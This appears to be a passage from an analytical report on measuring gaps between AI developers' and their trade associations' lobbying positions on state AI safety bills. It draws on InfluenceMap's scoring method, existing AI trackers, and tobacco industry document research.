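InfluenceMap scores associations the same way it scores companies, then rates each company's tie to each association from 1 to 10. A tie is stronger if the association has few members, if the company sits on its board or a key committee, or if a senior executive helps run it. It is weaker if the company has publicly disagreed with the association on climate policy. In the older document's example, an association has 2,000 members, 10 of which sit on its executive committee. Those 10 get a strength of 8, and the rest get 3.

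InfluenceMap also rates each association's power, partly by asking businesspeople, policymakers and civil society groups. The older document illustrates the calculation with a company that has six ties:

| Association | Organization score | Strength of tie | Power | Weight (strength × power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 10% | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 40% | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| 4 | 90% | 5 | 9 | 45 |
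| 5 | 40% | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The company's relationship score is 48%. A weighted average produces the same figure:

Relationship score = Σ(score × strength × power) ÷ Σ(strength × power) = 103.3 ÷ 213 ≈ 48%

This formula is a reconstruction, and it does not match every subtotal in the example. The weights make little difference here, because a simple average of the six scores would be 47%.

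The older document does give a formula for combining the two scores:

Overall rating = (1 − W) × organization score + W × relationship score

W is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the number, strength and importance of the company's ties, so that one or two memberships do not distort the rating. The current methodology combines the two scores and sorts the results into 16 performance bands from A+ to F.

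The bands are a poor guide to gaps. Suppose W is 0.3. A company that scores 80 while its associations score 40 has a 40-point gap and an overall rating of 68, which is a C+. A company with no gap gets the same rating if it and its associations all score 68.

### Critics of LobbyMap

InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia published by the conservative Capital Research Center, calls InfluenceMap an advocacy group. InfluenceMap calls itself a think tank and says it takes no positions on government policy. InfluenceWatch lists the European Climate Foundation, the ClimateWorks Foundation and the Ikea Foundation among InfluenceMap's funders, and names Ikea among the companies InfluenceMap rates highest. These ties are a fair reason to want outside checks on the scores, but InfluenceWatch does not identify any that are wrong.

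InfluenceMap defends its scores on the grounds that it uses external benchmarks, publishes the evidence behind every score and invites companies to report mistakes. This is a good answer to critics who suspect it of misquoting companies, but a weaker one to those who reject the benchmark. A critic who thinks the 1.5°C target costs too much will not accept scores based on it, and InfluenceMap favors the IPCC findings associated with the deepest emission cuts. It also chose the weights and rates the importance of each item itself. It says the results should be the same whoever does the scoring, but its methodology includes no figures on how often scorers agree.

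Companies have also objected to the relationship score. Responding to an InfluenceMap report on its lobbying, BP said it aimed for alignment with its trade associations but that their positions "reflect a compromise of the assorted views of the membership." InfluenceMap claims only that the score reflects what a company's associations do and how closely the company is tied to them. BP would be right to object if InfluenceMap presented the score as evidence of what BP itself wanted, but InfluenceMap acknowledges that its method does not show how companies make decisions internally.

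The discount for public disagreement partly answers BP's objection, but it also lets a company improve its score by publishing a statement while paying the same dues. Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap*, an explainer for businesses, says that more companies have been asking how InfluenceMap assesses them.

### Why AI is harder to score than climate

The Paris Agreement set a temperature goal to measure climate policies against, but governments have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk from AI. No body comparable to the IPCC, whose 195 member governments review its reports before publication, has worked out which safety duties would achieve that level.

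Government proposals cannot fill this role for AI, because governments disagree. A developer that backed SB 315 would agree with Illinois legislators but not with President Trump. InfluenceMap had a similar problem when the first Trump administration rejected the Paris Agreement. It scored lobbying on that administration's climate policies against the IPCC's findings instead, but there is no comparable source for scoring AI lobbying.

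An analyst can measure the gap between a developer and its trade association without a benchmark for good safety policy. If the developer supports a bill requiring third-party audits at +2 and the association opposes it at −2, the gap is four points. An analyst who thinks such audits are useless would agree with the association but calculate the same gap. To call either of them "misaligned" with safety, the analyst would have to say what good safety policy is and defend that view.

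A score for AI developers would also rest on much less evidence. InfluenceMap assesses more than 30,000 items a year and may have several hundred for a single company. There have been only a handful of major bills on frontier AI safety, and some developers have said nothing about several of them. One miscoded letter would barely change a LobbyMap score, but it could turn a developer's average on AI bills from positive to negative.

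Positions on AI change quickly. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024 and endorsed Illinois SB 315 less than two years later. LobbyMap's five-year window would cover both, and an average would make OpenAI look like a lukewarm supporter of state safety laws, which it was not at either time. For AI, it is better to compare the developer and the association on each bill before averaging.

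### A gap measure for AI

The measure below is this reference's own adaptation of LobbyMap, and nobody has validated it. It uses the −2 to +2 codes from the previous section. For developer *i*, association *j* and bill *b*:

- *s(i,b)* is the developer's score on the bill.
- *p(j,b)* is the association's score on the bill.
- *w(i,j)* is the strength of the tie between them.

The funded position, *F(i,b)*, is the weighted average of the associations' scores:

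F(i,b) = Σⱼ [w(i,j) × p(j,b)] ÷ Σⱼ w(i,j)

The sums include only associations that the developer was funding at the time and that took a position on the bill. The gap is the developer's score minus the funded position:

Gap(i,b) = s(i,b) − F(i,b)

The gap on each bill runs from −4 to +4, and a positive gap means the developer was more supportive than its associations. The developer's average gap is the mean over all bills on which both sides took a position. The analyst should report this average with its coverage, which is the number of those bills divided by the total in the set. To prevent cherry-picking, the analyst should choose the set of bills before coding any positions.

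The analyst could score tie strength as in the older InfluenceMap example, with 8 for a seat on the board or executive committee and 3 for ordinary membership. Suppose a developer supports an audit bill at +2. It has a board seat at an association that opposes the bill (−2) and is an ordinary member of one that raises concerns (−1). It also belongs to a third association, which is silent on the bill.

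F = [8 × (−2) + 3 × (−1)] ÷ (8 + 3) ≈ −1.7

The gap is about 3.7. With equal weights it would be 3.5, so the choice of weights hardly matters here. The weights are only a guess at how much influence a seat brings, so the analyst should say when a result depends on them.

This measure differs from LobbyMap in two main ways. It ignores how powerful each association is, because an association's influence doesn't change how far its positions can be attributed to a member. It also counts an association's position in full even when the developer publicly disagrees with it. A developer that criticizes its association but keeps funding it has the kind of gap the measure should detect. The criticism still matters for judging the developer's motives, so it should go in a separate column.

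A simple average can also hide disagreement when the bills point in different directions. Suppose a developer supports a safety bill that its association opposes, and opposes a moratorium on state AI laws that the association supports. The gaps are +4 and −4, which average to zero even though the two disagree completely on both bills. The analyst can fix this by reversing the scores on bills that would mainly remove duties from developers, so that a positive number always means support for stricter rules. The average is then +4. This requires a factual judgment about what a bill does, but no view on whether stricter rules are better. Some bills both add and remove duties, such as a federal safety law that overrides stronger state laws, and the analyst should score their main parts separately. Another option is to average the sizes of the gaps and ignore their signs, which also gives 4 but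 does not show which side favored stricter rules.

The funded position can also hide disagreement between associations. If one association supports a bill at +2 and another with equal weight opposes it at −2, the average is 0, and a neutral developer appears to have no gap. A developer could also shrink its gap by joining a small association that agrees with it while staying in a large one that doesn't. The analyst should therefore report the largest difference with any single association alongside the average.

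Silence is a bigger problem because it may not be random. If AI developers go quiet when their associations take unpopular positions, as consumer-facing companies did in Toenshoff's data, the average would leave out the bills with the most awkward disagreements. A small gap at 20% coverage therefore doesn't show that a developer is consistent. It helps to separately count the bills on which an association took a position and the developer did not.

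Because there are so few bills, the analyst should also recalculate the average leaving out each bill in turn. If a developer's gaps on three bills are 4, 1 and 0, its average is about 1.7, but without the first bill it is 0.5. In that case, the analyst should report that the developer and its associations clashed on one bill.

A low gap does not indicate good safety policy. A developer that opposes every safety bill, and pays associations that do the same, has a gap of zero. A ranking by gap alone would place it above a developer that supports the bills but belongs to the same associations, so any table of gaps should also show the developer's own scores. Developers and associations have taken enough positions on the state bills in California, New York and Illinois for a small first test.

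### Ideal points and text comparison

Political scientists have a more sophisticated way to compare organizations. Ideal-point models, like the one Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz used for interest groups and members of Congress, place everyone on a line according to which bills they supported. In a common version, the probability that organization *i* supports bill *b* is:

P(support) = Φ(βᵦ × xᵢ − αᵦ)

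Here *xᵢ* is the organization's place on the line, *αᵦ* reflects how hard the bill is to support, and *βᵦ* reflects how sharply it divides the two ends of the line. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. The model estimates these values together from the full table of positions. The distance between a developer and its association on the line would then measure how much they differ in general.

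This approach needs no benchmark of good policy, and it can compare two organizations that took positions on different bills, as long as other organizations' positions link those bills. It also uses the data to estimate which bills are most revealing, whereas the gap formula counts them all equally.

But the model assumes that one line, or a small number of them, explains most positions, and that each organization stays in roughly the same place. Neither assumption suits AI well. A developer may support safety rules and also want Congress to override state laws, and its views on chip exports may follow from neither position. The simple version also tends to place groups too close together when they oppose a bill for opposite reasons. A safety group that rejects a weak bill and an association that rejects any bill both count as "no" votes.

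The most serious problem for a gap analysis is that the model can obscure individual disagreements. If a developer and its association agreed on 19 bills and split on the twentieth, their estimated positions would usually be close, and the split would look like noise. That may be a good summary of their general outlook, but the split could be over the one bill that would have imposed third-party audits. With only five or six bills, the estimates would also be very uncertain and depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Ideal points would be more useful for showing where associations stand relative to legislators across hundreds of AI bills.

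Language models offer another route, because they can compare the documents themselves. In one method, a model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The analyst then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*:

Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is close to 1 when the texts are very similar. Using it to compare positions assumes that documents with similar content express similar positions, which is often false in lobbying. A letter supporting SB 315 because it requires independent audits and a letter opposing it for the same reason would share most of their vocabulary. A company's blog post and its association's formal letter might look quite different even if both supported the bill. The score therefore reflects the subject and style of two documents more than which side each takes.

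A better method is to give a language model the written coding rules and ask which position a document takes on a named bill. The question must be specific, because a model asked only about attitudes to AI regulation might rate CCIA's Illinois veto request as moderately supportive based on its friendly opening. A model may also draw on information about a company from its training data, and code a vague statement from Anthropic as more favorable to safety than the same words from Meta. The analyst can reduce this problem by removing names from the text first.

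Even then, the model should quote the passage it relied on so that a person can check it. The analyst should also calculate kappa between the model and human coders on documents where the answer is not obvious. Reading a few dozen letters about a few bills is probably quicker than using a model. Models are worthwhile for large consultations and for finding statements that a human search would miss.

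### Trackers that already cover AI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most prominent tracker that covers AI developers' lobbying. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. One indicator, on policy engagement, covers public statements, testimony, consultation responses, and participation in trade associations that lobby on safety.

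The entries for SB 315 show how the indicator treats associations:

| Company | Entry for SB 315 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly endorsed the bill |
| OpenAI | Endorsed the bill |
| Google DeepMind | CCIA, of which Google is a member, opposed it |
| Meta | CCIA, of which Meta is a member, opposed it |
| xAI | No public stance |

The Google and Meta entries give the position of their trade association, CCIA, instead of the companies' own. Using these entries as the companies' positions in the gap formula would produce a gap of zero with CCIA, because the formula would compare CCIA's position with itself. The correct entry for each company is a blank, unless a separate search finds a position.

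The Index also treats members of the same association inconsistently. It lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety transparency, under Google. TechNet also objected to the SB 315 audits two weeks before the cutoff, but the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention this. The two companies may not have been paying TechNet dues at the time, but the Index does not say so. As a result, it counts association lobbying as a mark against Google and Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic get credit for their endorsements with no such lobbying counted against them.

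The wording used to link companies to trade groups' positions also varies. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that industry groups "with ties to" Google DeepMind, including Tech:NYC and CCIA, opposed New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for large developers. In the next column, it wrote that Meta opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups," and named the same two associations along with the AI Alliance. Meta did help found Tech:NYC, so its tie may have been stronger. But the evidence showed only that the associations opposed the act, not that Meta had used them to do so. The 2026 edition keeps this difference in wording.

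Some entries depend on debatable coding choices. The 2026 edition lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, but under preemption it quotes an OpenAI letter urging California's governor to align with federal and global standards instead of adding separate state requirements. Some readers would count the letter as opposition to SB 53, and others as a general view on preemption. The Index does not explain its choice, so an analyst using it should check the letter.

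The grades contain even less information about associations than the entries do. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information sharing category, and the expert reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. If they weighted all ten equally, policy engagement would make up a tenth of the category grade and a sixtieth of the overall grade. Readers therefore cannot tell from Anthropic's B+ and Meta's D+ for information sharing how the reviewers judged the companies' own lobbying, let alone their associations' lobbying.

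The Index also judges which policy positions are better, which a gap measure avoids. Its guidance reserves an A for companies that advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards," and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. An organization that campaigns for AI safety can defend these standards, but CCIA would not accept them as neutral. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. The Index's dated statements and links are more useful for a gap analysis than its grades.

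AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, handles trade groups more usefully. Its notes on company advocacy list developers' positions on each bill separately from trade groups' positions, and name the developers each group represents. They also distinguish between registered positions that the Index groups together. On SB 1047, for example, Google registered "oppose unless amended" and Meta registered "concerns," both of which would get −1 on the scale used here. The Index says that Google opposed the bill and Meta lobbied against it, which a coder could easily enter as −2.

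The site is one person's work and includes his judgments of the companies' honesty alongside the record of their positions. It is also out of date. The Future of Life Institute, which uses the site's list of technical safety research in another part of its Index, says the site was last updated on September 15, 2025, before the dispute over SB 315 and before Anthropic left ITI. To cover 2026, an analyst would have to extend the notes using the original letters and hearing records, and add the dates of each developer's trade group memberships.

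## What the tobacco industry's internal documents showed

The scores in the previous section are based on public evidence, so they cannot show what a company asked its association to do. Outsiders had the same problem with cigarette makers and their trade groups until lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public. Tobacco is now one of the few industries where analysts can check what the public evidence suggested against those documents.

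### How the files became public

In 1994, an anonymous source sent Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, about 4,000 pages of documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The first research based on internal tobacco documents appeared the following year, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025).

Lawsuits made far more documents public. States had sued the industry over the cost of treating sick smokers, and in November 1998, 46 of them signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to open their litigation documents to the public. The agreement (Idaho Attorney General, 2018) also restricts the companies' lobbying, bans agreements to suppress research and sets rules for any new tobacco trade association.

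The settlement dissolved three industry bodies: the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*, the companies could re-form the Institute and the Center under closer oversight, but not the Council.

In a separate racketeering case brought by the federal government, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006 and ordered them to keep publishing documents from smoking and health lawsuits for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006). UCSF hosts the resulting archive and still adds to it. The American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* puts its size at 14 million documents.

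Even this archive has gaps. The Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) alleged that companies had destroyed documents and had involved lawyers in scientific work so that they could withhold it as confidential legal advice. The archive also has fewer documents from later years. In mid-2004, researchers found 115 Philip Morris documents dated 2003 and none dated 2004.

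### Who steered the trade bodies

Cigarette makers set up the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, originally as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and said it would fund independent research on smoking and health. In 1958 they set up the Tobacco Institute, which handled lobbying and publicity. Member companies funded both bodies roughly in proportion to their cigarette sales.

The Tobacco Institute's staff did not have the final word on its most sensitive positions. The Institute had an executive committee, a communications committee and a Committee of Counsel made up of the companies' top lawyers. Two visitors from the British tobacco industry reported in 1964 that a committee of senior lawyers set the American industry's policy on smoking and health, including its research and public relations.

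Lawyers also chose some of the research. The Council funded ordinary grants, which scientific advisers reviewed, and "special projects," many of which supported scientists who might testify for the industry. The Department of Justice alleged that lawyers recommended which special projects to fund and that six cigarette makers approved their recommendations. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, placed these projects under the heading "Joint Research Activity Directed by Defendants' Executives and Lawyers." She also described numbered "special accounts" that the lawyers ran.

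The companies also policed one another. In notes for a 1983 industry meeting, quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2017), British American Tobacco's lawyer argued for a united stand and wrote that "no member company should seek to exploit the smoking and health issue" to gain an advantage over rivals. An outsider could have mistaken the companies' agreement for several firms reaching the same conclusion separately.

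The companies disputed the government's account. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argued that the government had not met the specific requirements of racketeering law. After Kessler ruled, Philip Morris and its parent Altria said her decision was "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009) upheld the manufacturers' liability but dismissed the Council and the Institute from the case because they no longer existed. In 2010, the Supreme Court declined to hear further appeals.

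The appeals court reasoned that a company's intent depends on what particular employees knew and meant when they made or approved a statement. Because direct proof of this is rare, a judge may infer it from the circumstances. The case relied partly on such inference, even with millions of internal documents.

### How companies hid their funding of other groups

In the early 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing to classify secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. According to a Philip Morris strategy document, the industry could not discredit the agency over tobacco smoke alone, and its attack should be "part of a larger mosaic" of the EPA's opponents. The public relations firm APCO then set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which called research on secondhand smoke "junk science," according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*.

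The coalition's name did not mention tobacco, and it took up many other subjects, such as food additives and car emissions. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”*, concluded from internal documents that Philip Morris had recruited other industries and causes to obscure its role. Companies that joined over food additives might have sincerely cared about that issue, but their presence still made it harder to see who had started the campaign and why.

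Philip Morris also promoted new standards for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. One proposal was to disregard studies that found less than a doubling of risk. Living with a smoker raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly 20% to 30%, so the rule would have excluded even large, careful studies that found this increase. Between 1994 and 2000, organizers held seemingly independent seminars on such standards in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. According to UCSF (2001), Philip Morris was connected to all of them.

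Other companies and trade bodies used similar methods:

- **Ghostwriting.** British American Tobacco ghostwrote reports on advertising bans for the International Advertising Association. The named author, J. J. Boddewyn, did not disclose his ties to the industry in the 1983 and 1986 reports, according to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*. In 1989, he acknowledged in a journal that he had been a paid expert witness for it.
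- **Payment through lawyers.** In Southeast Asia, companies paid scientific consultants through the Washington law firm Covington & Burling. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that the consultants attended at least 34 conferences from 1988 to 1990.
- **Grants to allies.** A confidential Tobacco Institute budget, which Tufts University has catalogued, lists amounts for a labor committee, national organizations, state organizations and consultants.
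- **Borrowed voices.** SourceWatch's *APRI (Tob. Index)*, a wiki page, quotes a plan to seek studies, testimony and newspaper articles from groups such as Citizens for Tax Justice and the A. Philip Randolph Institute, a labor and civil rights organization.

A group named on a planning list may have refused to help or never received the request, and a group that took tobacco money may already have opposed cigarette taxes because they fall hardest on the poor. To show that the money changed a group's position, a researcher would need to know the group's position before it received the money.

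Trade associations outside tobacco could serve the same purpose. When Massachusetts tried to make companies disclose cigarette ingredients, Philip Morris used polling to identify which other industries it could most effectively recruit to oppose the requirement. *Hiding in the Shadows*, a study of the campaign, concludes that business groups and trade associations helped create an appearance of broad local opposition. This resembles Toenshoff's idea of shelter, except that Philip Morris organized some of the shelter itself.

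### Philip Morris and federal regulation

In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the FDA that power. Philip Morris, the industry's largest company, then began campaigning for Congress to do so. Other cigarette makers opposed the bills it preferred.

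Philip Morris's request for regulation is well documented, and the company's files show what it wanted and how that differed from what it said. This was not a gap in the sense used in this report, because the Tobacco Institute no longer existed and Philip Morris was not funding its rivals' opposition.

Philip Morris's shift toward supporting regulation began internally before it became public. In a 1998 memo that Landman describes, company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended supporting regulation, which he saw as a way to preserve the principle that adults may choose to accept the risks of smoking. In 1999, while the court case was still under way, an internal presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

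McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, used about 3,000 documents to reconstruct the company's campaign for FDA regulation. Philip Morris tested possible explanations for its new support for regulation on 12 focus groups. Participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so the company talked publicly about stability and predictability. In March 2001, Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, gave the board a broader reason, which was that regulation was part of a plan to have the public treat Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. The company's polling that month found that 50% of adults viewed it unfavorably, but only 35% did after learning that it supported FDA regulation.

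Parrish's speech is good evidence of the company's motives, because he had little reason to hide the commercial case from his own directors. The company wanted to improve its image, but it also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

In a public white paper, Philip Morris said the FDA should not be able to remove nicotine entirely or make cigarettes taste unappealing. The paper left out one of the company's main requirements, which was to keep the protection it had under a 1965 law. That law barred states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had interpreted it as blocking some lawsuits against cigarette makers. The company's strongest objection to a Senate draft was that it would repeal this protection, and its chief lobbyist told the senator's staff that Philip Morris would do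 everything in its power to kill the bill.

Philip Morris also hid its support for particular bills to avoid appearing to dictate terms to Congress. In June 2001, Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill by Representative Tom Davis and did not back it. Yet the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, draft letters and an opinion article for Davis to promote the bill. A coder using the −2 to +2 scale would have given Philip Morris −1 based on Parrish's statement, but its private position was probably +1 or +2.

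Philip Morris publicly described rivals that opposed the bills as obstructionists, but one of its lawyers privately told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed," because the bill would then look less friendly to tobacco. The rivals' opposition was apparently real, but it was poor evidence that the bill was tough on Philip Morris.

A third purpose was to divide public health groups, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). In 2004, Philip Morris and several of those groups backed the same bill, which differed in many ways from the ones the company had preferred in 2001. The Senate supported the bill, but it did not survive negotiations with the House. McDaniel and Malone thought Philip Morris probably knew it would fail, but this was a guess, because they had no company documents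 from that year. Later events count against that guess, since Congress passed a law in June 2009 giving the FDA authority over tobacco, and the head of Altria endorsed it.

Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, criticized the law as a compromise with Philip Morris. The law required large graphic warnings, which the company had resisted, and let states restrict tobacco advertising. But it also barred the FDA from removing all nicotine and stopped states from setting most product standards. Glantz and colleagues argued that almost any such law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company was the market leader. Philip Morris could therefore have sincerely wanted regulation while working to keep it mild.

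### CVS leaves the Chamber

On June 30, 2015, the *New York Times* reported that the US Chamber of Commerce and its foreign affiliates were lobbying against smoking restrictions around the world. A letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited this reporting and noted that the Chamber's chief executive had personally lobbied to protect the tobacco industry's ability to sue governments under future treaties.

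CVS Health, a pharmacy chain with about 7,800 stores, resigned from the Chamber on July 7. It had stopped selling tobacco the year before, giving up about $2 billion a year in sales (Fortune, 2015). The company told the *Times* it was "surprised to read recent press reports" about the Chamber's position on tobacco abroad (Hakim, 2015, *CVS Health Quits U.S. Chamber Over Stance on Smoking*). The Chamber replied that it did not support smoking but defended the rights of tobacco businesses (Kennedy, 2015, *CVS Deserts Chamber Of Commerce Over Smoking Stance*).

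If CVS really was surprised, a large company can pay dues for years without knowing about a campaign that contradicts one of its best-known policies, which would support the defense that membership does not show agreement. But a company that had known, and did not mind until the press found out, would also claim to be surprised. No archive of CVS's files exists to show whether it knew.

CVS's resignation from the Chamber ended the gap within about a week of the news, but leaving was easier for CVS than for many other members. CVS no longer sold tobacco, and staying would have undermined its expensive effort to present itself as a health company. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (2015) and other health groups urged companies on the Chamber's board to get the lobbying stopped or leave too. A member that relied on the Chamber for help with taxes or trade would have had more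 to lose by following that advice.

### Which public signs to trust

In the 1990s, an analyst of the tobacco industry could see who signed letters, which firms ran a campaign and what its members said. The table compares this with what researchers later learned from internal files and public records.

| Public sign | What happened in tobacco | Value to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| A payment in a public filing | Filings showed that tobacco companies supplied over 99% of the money for a California "coalition" in 2016 | Reliable proof of funding |
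| Shared lawyers, consultants or publicists | APCO and Covington & Burling connected tobacco companies to seemingly separate efforts | A good lead, but such firms have many clients |
| Repeated wording | Groups with no stake in tobacco also adopted "sound science" | Weak for slogans; long identical passages would be stronger |
| Spending peaks before a vote | Companies spent over $90 million against tobacco taxes on the ballot in three states in 2016 | Shows effort, but ballot campaigns always peak before the vote |
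| A broad coalition | Philip Morris recruited other industries to widen its fights | Often misleading |
| Agreement among companies | The companies pressed one another not to break ranks | Misleading as evidence of independent views |
| Opposition from rivals | Philip Morris found it politically useful | Misleading as evidence that a bill was tough |
| A denial of support for a bill | Philip Morris helped promote a bill it said it did not back | Misleading |

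The California case shows how much disclosure rules matter. The committee opposing a higher cigarette tax called itself a coalition of taxpayers, educators, health professionals, police, labor and small businesses. State law required it to report its donors, so the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids could trace its funding without leaked documents. The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition had no such duty, so outsiders needed internal documents to establish who was behind it. Analysts have a similar problem with AI coalitions that do not declare their sponsors.

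In 2020, Philip Morris International and a grantee of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the company funded, both used the phrase "junk science." *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* treats the phrase as part of a wider pattern. But people in many industries were using it by then, so the phrase alone could not have identified the funder.

Researchers have mostly studied campaigns that the files had already exposed. They have not taken a random sample of coalitions with a given warning sign, such as sharing a publicist with a large company, and counted how many had a hidden sponsor, so nobody knows how often these signs give false alarms. Suppose one coalition in ten has a secret sponsor, and 80% of those coalitions share a publicist with a large company, but so do 40% of the others. Among 100 coalitions, 8 of the 10 with secret sponsors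 and 36 of the 90 without would show the sign. Only 8 of those 44, or about 18%, would have a secret sponsor, so the sign would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

The researchers' own views are another reason to treat their findings with caution. Many of them work in tobacco control and went looking for misconduct. The American Legacy Foundation, an antismoking organization created by the settlement, helped fund McDaniel and Malone's study. The archive is public, so readers can check the study's quotations, but it is much harder to judge whether the roughly 15,000 documents McDaniel and Malone set aside would have changed their conclusions.

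### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

For decades, cigarette makers denied facts about their products that their own scientists accepted, and the racketeering verdict rested on those deceptions. By contrast, several chief executives of AI developers publicly warn of catastrophic risks. A developer that supports audits while its trade association opposes them is inconsistent, but neither has necessarily said anything false. US law also protects attempts to persuade the government, and in the tobacco case the appeals court withheld that protection only from fraud and deliberate misrepresentation.

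Philip Morris after 2000 is a closer match, because it was describing its products as risky while negotiating over how strict the rules would be. Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018), in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, note that it was the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive, and it did so in the same year that it began asking for regulation. Openness about risk therefore does not show that a company wants strong rules. It is more useful to ask which conditions an AI developer attaches to its support for regulation. Preemption is an obvious one to check, given what Philip Morris left out of its white paper.

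The trade bodies also differ in their membership. A handful of companies that sold nearly the same product funded and directed the Tobacco Institute, so outsiders could fairly attribute its positions to any of them. Most members of TechNet and ITI do not build advanced AI models. Treating ITI as the Tobacco Institute of AI would greatly overstate the influence one developer gains by paying dues.

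The harms of AI are also less certain than those of tobacco. By the time Philip Morris changed its position, researchers attributed about 440,000 US deaths a year to tobacco. Much of the argument over AI safety bills concerns disasters that have not happened, and a trade association can doubt that audits would prevent them without contradicting established science.

Nobody has an archive of AI developers' files comparable to UCSF's archive of tobacco industry documents. The developers' documents that have surfaced, such as OpenAI's paper to EU officials and Anthropic's draft bill, show what a company asked of a government directly, but not what it asked of its trade associations. Tobacco researchers could sometimes learn what tobacco companies asked of theirs from committee papers and budgets.

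## What developers and their associations said about state AI safety bills

AI developers' requests to their associations are mostly private, but many of the letters that developers and associations have sent about state bills are public. Six measures from 2024 to 2026 allow some comparison: two from California, one each from New York, Connecticut and Illinois, and a proposal still pending in Massachusetts. The codes below use the −2 to +2 scale described earlier.

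### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and guard against catastrophic risks, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

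Anthropic's position changed as the bill changed. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. Under those changes, companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but the state would not dictate the plan's contents. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the company was liable. Anthropic also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, from the bill.

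Anthropic's "support if amended" letter is hard to code. The company wanted to keep the duty to have a safety plan, which suggests +1. But it also wanted to remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred, and a coder who considers that power central to the bill would enter −1.

Anthropic's second letter is clearer and gets +1. On August 21, after legislators had made many of the changes, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but that the company was not certain of this. It still had concerns about the audit rules, the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and short deadlines for reporting incidents.

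On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, a letter opposing the bill. The letter scores −2. OpenAI supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should handle threats such as biological weapons. It proposed no amendments.

Google's "oppose unless amended" and Meta's "concerns" each get −1. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist." The Markup (2024) reported that Microsoft also sent lawmakers a letter, but Microsoft's entry is blank because we do not have its exact position. Elon Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass the bill, but he was giving his own view and did not mention xAI, so the company's entry is also blank.

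The associations were more uniformly opposed. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in March, and in May SIIA (2024) published another coalition letter opposing it. O'Boyle (2024) opposed it for the Chamber of Progress, and NetChoice (2024) joined a letter asking for a veto. On September 6, CCIA, TechNet and other groups signed a veto request from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024). The AI Alliance repeated its earlier concerns about open-source AI while Newsom was deciding.

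Anthropic and the coalition wrote their letters about two weeks apart, on nearly the same text. Anthropic called the amended bill "substantially improved," while the coalition wrote that the changes had touched only "issues at the edges" and that the bill could not be fixed. But there is no dated evidence that Anthropic belonged to any of these associations in 2024, so their disagreement does not count as a gap.

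### SB 53 and OpenAI's change of position

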